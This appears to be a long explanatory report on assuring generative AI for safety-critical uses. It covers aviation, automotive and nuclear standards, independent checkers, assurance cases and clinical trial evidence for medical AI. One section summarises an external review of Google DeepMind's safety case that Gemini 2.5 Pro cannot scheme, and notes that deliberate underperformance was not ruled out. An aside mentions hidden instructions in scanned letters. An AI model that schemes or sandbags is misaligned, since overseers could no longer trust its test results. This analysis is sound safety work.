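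Before anyone changes the code, the developer works out which requirements and tests the change could affect, and repeats those tests afterwards. The demands also grow with the consequences of failure. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects, and none where failure would not affect safety. Similarly, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the car standard recommends software methods more or less strongly depending on the risk.

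Bloomfield and Rushby condense all this into three properties, taken from a proposal for certifying future American aircraft. "Intent" means the specifications capture what the system must do. "Correctness" means the implementation meets the specifications, and "innocuity" means anything else in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. For example, a programmer who installs a whole library to use one mathematical function must show that the unused functions are harmless.

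### Which demands carry over

| Demand | For a generative model | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Carries over | Start from the use and keep adding to the failure table |
| Specify the behaviour completely | Fails | Specify the software around the model |
| Trace each requirement to code | Fails | Test whether each requirement holds, without knowing why |
| Cover the structure with tests | Fails | Test on a random sample of real records |
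| Control every change | Carries over, changed | Record every version and repeat all the tests |
| Demand more rigour for worse consequences | Carries over, changed | Test more, add checks and rely less on the model |
| Verify the work independently | Carries over | Keep the test records from the supplier and the project team |

The first difficulty in applying these standards is that generative models lack a specification. Adelard points out that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably program the task without AI. When developers train a model on labelled examples, the examples act as a rough specification. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model to write medication summaries doesn't have even that, because the supplier didn't choose the training data for that task.

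Innocuity is even harder to establish, because the hospital's requirements cover a tiny part of what a language model can do. The same model can write poems, give legal advice or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a scanned letter, and no engineer can remove everything except the ability to summarise medication. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of designing them beforehand, and that some unexpected behaviour appears only in tests that resemble real use.

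Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a language model but nearly worthless as a test of it. The program that runs the model performs much the same arithmetic for every input, so producing one summary may execute almost all of its code. The important differences between models are in their weights, which structural coverage doesn't measure. Engineers can still analyse the program to show that it won't crash, but Adelard explains that they can't fill the gaps between tests by assuming that similar inputs produce similar outputs. A model may summarise two records correctly and fail on a third that looks like a mixture of them.

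Change control still applies to generative models, but it requires more retesting. With conventional software, engineers can usually show that a correction leaves unrelated parts unchanged. Retraining a model can alter its output for any input, so correcting one error may introduce unrelated ones. Engineers therefore can't limit retesting to the behaviour they meant to correct.

The distinction between random and systematic failures is also less clear for generative models. Adelard regards a trained model's failures as systematic in principle, but recommends treating them as random because nobody can identify in advance the inputs that cause them. Engineers therefore have to use statistics meant for worn parts, such as relays, to analyse design flaws. The comparison is imperfect because relays wear out at different times, and a second copy of a model adds very little protection as a backup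 since it shares every flaw of the first.

Worse consequences should still require stronger evidence. But the extra evidence that DO-178C requires at its higher levels, such as fuller structural coverage, is the kind a supplier can't produce for a generative model, however hard it works. Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. If a hazard is too serious for the evidence available, the hospital has to give the model a smaller role or surround it with parts that do meet the standard.

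### How newer documents adapt

Until recently, safety standards mostly either omitted AI or ruled it out. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was an early attempt to connect AI with IEC 61508. As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by the AI's role and by how well existing methods apply to the technology.

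The AI's role determines its usage level. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a working safety-related system, and B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use to develop one. In each pair, the number 1 means the resulting function can make decisions automatically. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the function act more often. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two. A model that decides when to stop an infusion pump would be at A1, and one that helps write the pump's software would be at B1.

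An AI system belongs to technology class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing safety standards, class II if they can do so only partly and need additional methods, and class III if they can't. A large language model probably belongs in class III, which would make level D the easiest role to justify.

Designers therefore have a reason to claim level D too readily. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. Its designers assign it to level D because a separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But operators might enter a room because the prediction shows no gas there, and the shutdown system would not necessarily protect them. Adelard warns that an AI component with no connection to the safety function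 can cause harm in this way, by misleading people involved in that function.

ISO/IEC is developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers all types of AI technology unless the text states otherwise, with specific details on machine learning. That would include language models, but the document may not include a method for free text.

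*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the car safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. A camera system can mistake a pedestrian for a statue without any part being broken, just as a tool can omit warfarin. Under ISO 21448, engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones. The hospital can do something similar, using its failure table for known failures and I. J. Good's estimate for unseen ones. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a development process for AI in vehicles that covers AI-specific hazards, training data quality and monitoring on the road.

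In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324, which sets out a development process for machine-learning components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 that, as Tan describes it, distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team. The paper also adds checks on data and training to the usual development process. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

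Adelard's report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator, gives generative models more attention. UK nuclear operators normally justify a computer system by showing that its development was excellent and by having someone independent assess the result. Adelard finds both difficult for AI. Good practice for developing models is still unsettled and quickly goes out of date, and an outside assessor can do little with a trained model except test it.

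Instead, Adelard suggests three claims that an operator could make about a system that contains AI:

- the AI's failures can't cause a hazard;
- its failures could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system prevent it;
- its failures do add some risk, but the AI prevents greater ones, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

The hospital could use each of the three for different failures. It might accept misspelt brand names under the first and rely on the comparison with the pharmacy's list under the second. It would need the third for omissions that neither the program nor the pharmacist can catch. Adelard also expects a system that only retrieves relevant documents to be much easier to justify than one that summarises them. A hospital that can't support its claims for a summary tool could buy a search tool instead, which would save the doctor less time but let her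 read the original documents.

None of these documents gives an operator a complete method for justifying a language model in a safety-critical role.

| Document | Status | Coverage of generative models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, for information only | Possible in principle, but no specific method |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; comments on a draft of part 3 closed in April 2026 | Within its general scope |
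| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Not specific to them, though its reasoning applies |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 as a specification, not a full standard | Addresses AI in road vehicles generally |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft in October 2026, according to Tan | Concentrates on supervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published 2024 as guidance | Concentrates on more conventional machine learning |
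| Report for the ONR | Final version March 2026; advice, not regulation | Discusses them directly |

### The independent checker

Most of these documents come back to the design that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, an independent checker that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Suppose a model proposes drug doses and a verified rule blocks any dose outside the limits for the patient's weight. If 1% of the proposed doses are unsafe and the rule misses one unsafe dose in 1,000, the share of doses that are unsafe and reach the patient is

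0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 300,000 clean trials. Testing the model separately takes a few hundred, and conventional verification can provide the evidence for the rule.

Multiplying the model's failure probability by that of the rule that checks its doses works only if the two failures are independent. Suppose someone enters a baby's weight as 70 kg instead of 7.0. The model uses this weight to propose ten times the right dose, and the rule uses it to calculate a limit ten times too high. The rule therefore accepts the overdose, even though it is working as its programmers intended.

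Let p be the rate of unsafe proposals, k the share of them that the rule is able to catch, and m the share of those that it misses anyway. The rate of unsafe doses that get through is then

p(1 − k + km)

If wrong patient weights cause 5% of the unsafe proposals, k is 0.95 and about one dose in 2,000 is unsafe and gets through, roughly 50 times the original estimate. Making the rule ten times more reliable hardly helps, because doses based on wrong weights still pass. Comparing each weight with the patient's age helps far more, reducing the rate to about one in 17,000 if it catches nine in ten of the wrong weights.

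Overrides can do even more harm. Suppose the rule also blocks 2% of safe doses. Only about a third of its blocks are then correct, so doctors will learn to expect false alarms. If they override one correct block in ten, they will let through about one unsafe dose in every 1,000 doses, however well engineers have verified the rule. A rule that doctors can override needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a low miss rate, and the hospital has to measure both. Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenes, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

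A rule can also be incomplete. Tan distinguishes a checker's soundness, meaning that it enforces its written rule correctly, from the rule's fidelity, meaning that the rule captures what people need. A program can correctly enforce "no more than 10 mg per kilogram" and still pass a dose that is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. Verification can establish soundness, but someone who understands medicine has to judge fidelity.

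Yang and Wang's experiment shows how hard it can be to repair a rule. To catch what their monitor had missed, they propose a rule that forbids calling a real pedestrian a statue. A simulator records which objects are pedestrians, but on a road the monitor would need its own reliable way to recognise them, which the detector had just failed to do.

Blocking a model's output is useful only if there is something safe to do next. A vehicle may be able to stop, or to slow down and hand control to the driver. If a rule blocks a dose that a model has calculated, a doctor has to calculate it instead, perhaps late at night and after months of relying on the model. Adelard thinks a conventional program will rarely be able to take over an AI system's task, so the fallback will usually be a person.

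Checkers are most useful when there is time to apply them before anyone acts on the output. Tan had a language model write a computer-aided design program for a section of aircraft wing, and accepted the program only if it passed 23 automatic checks, which it did on the first attempt. One success is almost no evidence of how often the model would succeed, but a failure would only have meant another attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The results looked favourable, but Tan's rules also required evidence that the calculation was precise enough. Where that evidence was missing, the workflow referred the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass. The demonstration covers one part, and Tan does not claim that the wing section is safe or certified.

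### When the output is prose

No rule as simple as a dose limit can check a free-text assessment. Suppose a model writes that a patient's chest pain is probably muscular and that she can go home. A program can check that the quoted test results match the record, that every drug mentioned exists, and that the required headings are present. It can't determine whether "probably" is justified, whether the conclusion follows from the results, or whether the assessment fails to account for an important symptom.

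By the same formula, if 1% of assessments contain a dangerous error and simple rules can catch only 40% of those errors (k = 0.4), even a checker that applies the rules perfectly leaves a dangerous error in 0.6% of assessments, or about one in 170. To lower that rate further, the hospital would have to raise k.

A hospital can make a language model's output easier to check by asking the model to fill in a form instead of writing freely. A program can check a list of drugs, doses and dates much more thoroughly than a paragraph. But a form has no place for a nurse's remark that a patient seems confused about her tablets, and the hospital may have bought a language model because it can handle such remarks. Adelard makes the general point that the more tightly engineers restrict an AI system's output, the easier it is to monitor and the less valuable it becomes.

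The hospital could also check the action instead of the text. Whatever the assessment recommends, conventional software could block staff from recording a discharge for chest pain until the patient has had a heart tracing and a blood test with normal results. This limits the harm from a wrong assessment. It works where people can state the conditions for an action in advance, but doesn't help when the text itself is the product, such as a briefing that changes what a minister believes.

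A second language model can read prose, but its errors may be correlated with the first model's, and conventional verification can't establish that the second model is reliable.

### The assurance case

The hospital must now combine its evidence in an assurance case, which engineers usually call a safety case when the subject is safety. It consists of a top claim, sub-claims that together support it, evidence for each sub-claim, and an explanation of why the evidence is enough. A defeater is a reason some part of the argument might be wrong.

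The hospital's top claim might be that doctors admitting adult emergency patients may prescribe from the current version's summaries without opening the full record, because omitted anticoagulants will cause at most one serious bleed in five years. Part of the case would look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The tool omits an anticoagulant from at most one summary in 2,500 | 7,500 trials without an omission | The answer key may omit the same drugs |
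| Pharmacists catch at least half of the omissions | They caught 25 of 50 inserted omissions | The true share could be as low as 37% |
| At most one missed omission in 20 causes a serious bleed | Past cases and specialists' judgement | There may be too few past cases |
| The system in use is the one the hospital tested | A contract that fixes the version | The supplier may change it without notice |

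The hospital has to deal with each defeater in the table before it approves the tool. If pharmacists catch only 37% of omissions, the tool's limit becomes one omission in 3,150 summaries, and the hospital needs about 9,450 clean trials. It can run about 1,950 more trials, insert more errors to measure the catch rate more precisely, or openly accept the remaining doubt.

The argument also needs a reason to believe that the four sub-claims are enough. All four could be true and the patient could still bleed because the hospital's record never mentioned her anticoagulant. Chen and colleagues describe how this reasoning fits into Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which adds "side claims" to justify each step of an argument. Here, the side claim would be that the four sub-claims cover every way an omission could lead to a bleed, and a reviewer could challenge it directly.

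Doubts accumulate as the argument gets longer. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims, it can be only about 80% sure that all four are true, unless it has reason to think that they would be true or false together. A case with 50 well-supported sub-claims can therefore be much weaker than it looks. Keeping the argument short helps, as does spending most effort on the sub-claims that would do the most damage if false.

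Language models make a safety case harder to maintain. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases rely on a stable system with known ways of failing. Many arguments about AI instead rest on a system being no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody ever certified those. Like DNV, Lee and colleagues recommend linking claims to evidence, and they would include live monitoring results in that evidence.

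### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared this one had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

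Critics of assurance cases see this as a general weakness. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a long document with a tidy structure can make a weak argument look thorough. Chen and colleagues note that teams sometimes draw the diagrams to document decisions they have already made. Generative models could make this worse by producing polished cases with almost no effort. Adelard already lists drafting safety cases as a possible use of generative models in the nuclear industry.

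Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the system write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Under Assurance 2.0, which has a similar aim, authors should look for defeaters, answer them or openly accept them as remaining risks, and have other people try to refute the argument. A reviewer can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

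This is a good reply to the criticism, but a method can't guarantee that people will use it honestly. A team under pressure can list only the defeaters it knows how to answer. Chen and colleagues, who build on Assurance 2.0 and include an employee of the self-driving company Wayve, acknowledge that confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters are still problems. They propose templates that cover the whole development process. These may stop teams from forgetting a topic, but Haddon-Cave criticised the habit of filling in templates. The choice of reviewer probably matters more than the notation, especially whether the reviewer is free to give an unwelcome answer.

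### An outside review of a developer's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of challenge to a safety case published by Google DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests indicated Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked them.

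The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but found gaps in almost every part. The argument did not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other surrounding software. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Gmail. Any of these ambiguities could greatly change the risk.

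They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident involved concealment. An insider, or a model, with permission to make one important change might do comparable harm before anyone could react.

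The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a damaging change, but not how easily a model could make one on purpose. They still put the burden of proof back on the developer, whose case offered little evidence for the premise beyond an analogy with human employees.

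The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The case also relied on human oversight without saying how it would work in practice. It presented evidence about the model but very little about the organisation that would operate it.

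The review isn't an independent test of its method, which Bloomfield helped create. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may hold evidence it didn't publish. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They describe the gaps they found as typical of the field.

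Six people spent about a day a week for three months on a single round of comments. They believe that closer contact would have let them return the case early and ask for the missing definitions before spending time on the rest. The hospital could arrange a similar early check with little effort. Before its own staff complete the assurance case, it could ask a pharmacist from another hospital, with no stake in the purchase, to read the top claim and write the best argument she can against it.

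## Evidence for reliance in medicine

A pharmacist from another hospital who argued against the assurance case would probably ask whether patients do better when doctors use the tool. The accepted way to answer that question in medicine is a randomised trial, in which researchers use chance to decide which patients receive the new kind of care, then compare the two groups' outcomes. Drug companies have to run such trials before they can sell most new drugs, but few AI systems have been through one.

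In some respects, medicine is a fairly good sector for collecting evidence on whether to rely on an AI system. Doctors often learn the right answer, though it can take months. A clinician can usually take over if the system fails, and patients rarely try to deceive it. Most errors harm one patient at a time, so a hospital has a chance to notice a problem and stop using the system, although the harm to that patient may be permanent.

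### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about a medical AI system comes in roughly five stages, each closer to real care than the one before and usually more expensive.

| Step | What it can justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam or benchmark score | Choosing which models to test further | Whether the model can handle real, untidy cases |
| Test on one hospital's old cases | An estimate of the failure rate on similar cases there | Whether the result holds elsewhere |
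| External validation | Expecting similar accuracy at similar sites | Whether the system works with live data at a new site |
| Silent running | Letting a few doctors use it under supervision | What doctors will do with its output |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Relying on that version, used in the same way in similar places | Rare harms, new versions and very different settings |

Models now do very well on the first step, answering exam questions. In a 2026 comparison reported by TechTarget, a trade publication, Gemini answered 97.4% of 500 medical licensing questions correctly, GPT 94.2% and Claude 90.2%. Two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. Yet in the NOHARM benchmark, clinical search tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe harm. A hospital that chose a product by its exam score might pick one that gives more dangerous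 advice.

Exam questions also supply all the relevant findings at once. Mass General Brigham describes a study in which 21 models instead received the details of 29 published cases in stages. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but each failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could still explain the symptoms. A doctor who drops a dangerous condition from that list too early may never order the test that would reveal it.

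Other benchmarks test for problems that knowledge questions miss. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, which tested 16 models on pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. The models often predicted a different risk of death or different healthcare costs for the two patients. They averaged 0.11 on consistency across race, and none scored above 0.5.

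Even a very good result at this stage mainly justifies further testing. A team from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported in *Science* in April 2026 that a language model outperformed physicians on many reasoning tasks, including emergency-room decisions. According to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), the team concluded that medical AI was ready for carefully controlled trials.

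The middle steps can show that a system performs worse than it did in its developer's own tests, as external validation did with Epic's sepsis model. They can't show whether patients benefit, because a doctor may ignore a correct warning or already know about the problem.

Trials can answer that, but researchers have to choose what to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that a change in doctors' notes is easier to attribute to a model than a change in deaths, but deaths matter more. At least one AI system has reduced deaths in a trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a trial with 15,965 patients in which software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3%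 in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The software predicts risk and doesn't write text, so this result isn't evidence for language models.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested whether AI could do part of the work of reading mammograms in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual two readings or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

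The final results come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
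| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support also detected 29% more cancers, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than others, and their number is the best available measure of what screening missed. Detecting more cancers is weaker evidence of benefit than reducing interval cancers, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding those leads to unnecessary surgery or drugs.

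The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish the two. The higher sensitivity could also partly reflect such harmless cancers, because the extra detections alone would have raised it to about 78%, even with interval cancers unchanged at 93.

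The fall in interval cancers could also be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse than the usual method by more than a set margin of 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI support met the non-inferiority criterion. But the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or about 17 more among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group.

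The trial is still strong evidence that a screening programme short of radiologists can use this method to drop the second reading of lower-risk mammograms without missing many more cancers. It doesn't support dropping the remaining radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that starting is rather easy, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computers. A region whose X-ray machines differ from those in the trial should still run the software first without acting on its scores. If the new images lower the scores, cancers that should have had two readings will get only one.

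### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The strongest field evidence for language models comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinical officers must acknowledge a red alert but can then carry on as before.

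Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and ran it for the others without showing them its output. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the rated visits where the clinician didn't have the tool.

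During the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who didn't. Penda then coached staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and told each clinician how they compared with others. The improvement therefore came from the tool and this campaign together, so a clinic that only buys the software shouldn't expect the same result.

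The physicians also judged care entirely from the notes, which the tool was prompting clinicians to improve. If a clinician examined a patient properly but wrote little down, an alert could improve the clinician's rating without changing the patient's care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even so, every clinician in the AI group who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

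A team led mainly from outside Penda and OpenAI then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

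After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (uncertainty range 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but neither figure shows that the tool helped.

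Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. But only about 20 in 1,000 patients fail, so 13 fewer would be a large improvement, and the benefit could be more than modest. The trial may also have missed benefits that take longer to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Missing a defect like that might cause no visible problem within 14 days.

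The tool did improve the notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model, which excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

The safety results are reassuring but limited. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. However, reviewers can't always tell whether advice contributed to a death. By the 3/n rule, finding no attributable events among 4,693 patients is also compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death.

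The trial also tested how well clinicians reviewed the AI's advice. Experts examined 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and considered 918 safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought only 284 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses were justified.

An earlier safety study at the same network suggests that clinicians also accepted bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the tool made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters and that clinicians at least partly adopted them in 59% of those cases, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. In the trial, clinicians at least partly followed 77% of the red-alert advice, so they may have been a little warier of harmful advice, but the samples differ too much to be sure.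 A hospital still shouldn't assume that advice is safe because clinicians can reject it.

GPT-4o was already old when the trial results appeared. Newer models may do better, but this evidence doesn't apply to them, and most recent trials of them use an easier outcome. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, for example, 97 participants worked through written kidney cases. This design can show whether doctors give better answers, but not whether their patients' health improves.

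### What the FDA requires

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The riskiest devices must go through a more demanding approval process.

In October 2025, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published a summit report on AI that criticised the results of this system. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report's observation that "clearance does not necessarily require demonstration of improved clinical outcomes". The JAMA report adds that many tools are outside the FDA's authority, so often nobody has measured their effects on health. It also expresses doubt that the FDA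 can regulate generative tools by their intended use, as it does other devices, because one tool can have so many uses.

Tobey and colleagues also describe a study of about 1,000 AI devices. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not been clinically tested, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat clearance as proof that patients will benefit. The change control plans that let companies update cleared devices don't provide that proof either. A randomised trial may not be necessary for every device, and the Penda trial shows that one could require many patients. For software that only measures the size of a heart chamber, accuracy may be enough.

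Some software needs no clearance at all. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision. Software that advises patients directly is generally a device, as the training organisation CITI Program notes.
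4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in its January final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency's commissioner presented this and a companion document on wellness products as a way to promote AI innovation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the FDA issued both without asking for public comment. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the two documents.

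The fourth condition is hard to apply to language models. It exempts software on the grounds that doctors don't have to rely on it, but it depends on what the developer intends, and a doctor with two minutes per patient may accept every recommendation even if the screen explains each one. The hospital's summary tool is an extreme case because its whole purpose is to save the doctor from reading the record. A supplier might still argue that the tool is exempt because each entry links to its source. If that argument succeeded, the hospital's own tests might be the only independent evidence about the tool.

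The rules for generative AI devices are still unsettled, since the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper sets no requirements. Tobey and colleagues report that by February 2026 the agency had not approved any generative AI device for mental health, although it had given at least two a designation that speeds up review. Some companies probably avoid FDA review by describing their chatbots as wellness products.

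### Notes, scans and treatment advice

The evidence needed to justify relying on a system depends on its use. When a model drafts a consultation note, the doctor who edits it was in the room and can recognise many of its mistakes. The hospital needs to know how often serious errors occur, how many of them doctors catch and whether the tool saves time, but it doesn't need a trial that measures deaths.

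Even the time saving is uncertain. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 physicians wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited a model's draft finished each discharge summary about a minute sooner on average, but the true effect could range from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. Referral letters took longer with a model's draft. The hospital's medication tool needs stronger evidence than a note-drafting tool, because the admitting doctor hasn't read the record and can't check the summary from memory.

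When software decides which scans get a second reading, its mistakes can go unnoticed because fewer people look at the scans it classes as safe. Evaluators therefore have to follow up patients with apparently normal scans, as the MASAI researchers did. A hospital group can run such an evaluation without randomising each patient. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to switch fracture-detection software on and off in alternate months at three groups of hospitals, with the groups that start with it on chosen at random. However, using the software could change how staff read X-rays in the months without it, for better or worse, which would make the two conditions harder to compare.

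Treatment advice that no clinician reviews needs the most evidence but has the least. The Penda trial can't support relying on such advice, because clinicians made every decision. The trial by Bean and colleagues is discouraging, since members of the public got little benefit from models that did well on their own. Advice can also be wasteful even when it isn't wrong. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians chose.

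Google's experimental system AMIE has come closer to this use, though only under supervision. In 2025, 98 patients described their symptoms to it in writing before urgent primary care appointments in Boston, and it suggested possible diagnoses. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the clinicians who watched the conversations never had to stop one for safety, but noted one invented statement and clarified medical points in five cases. According to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026), the eventual diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

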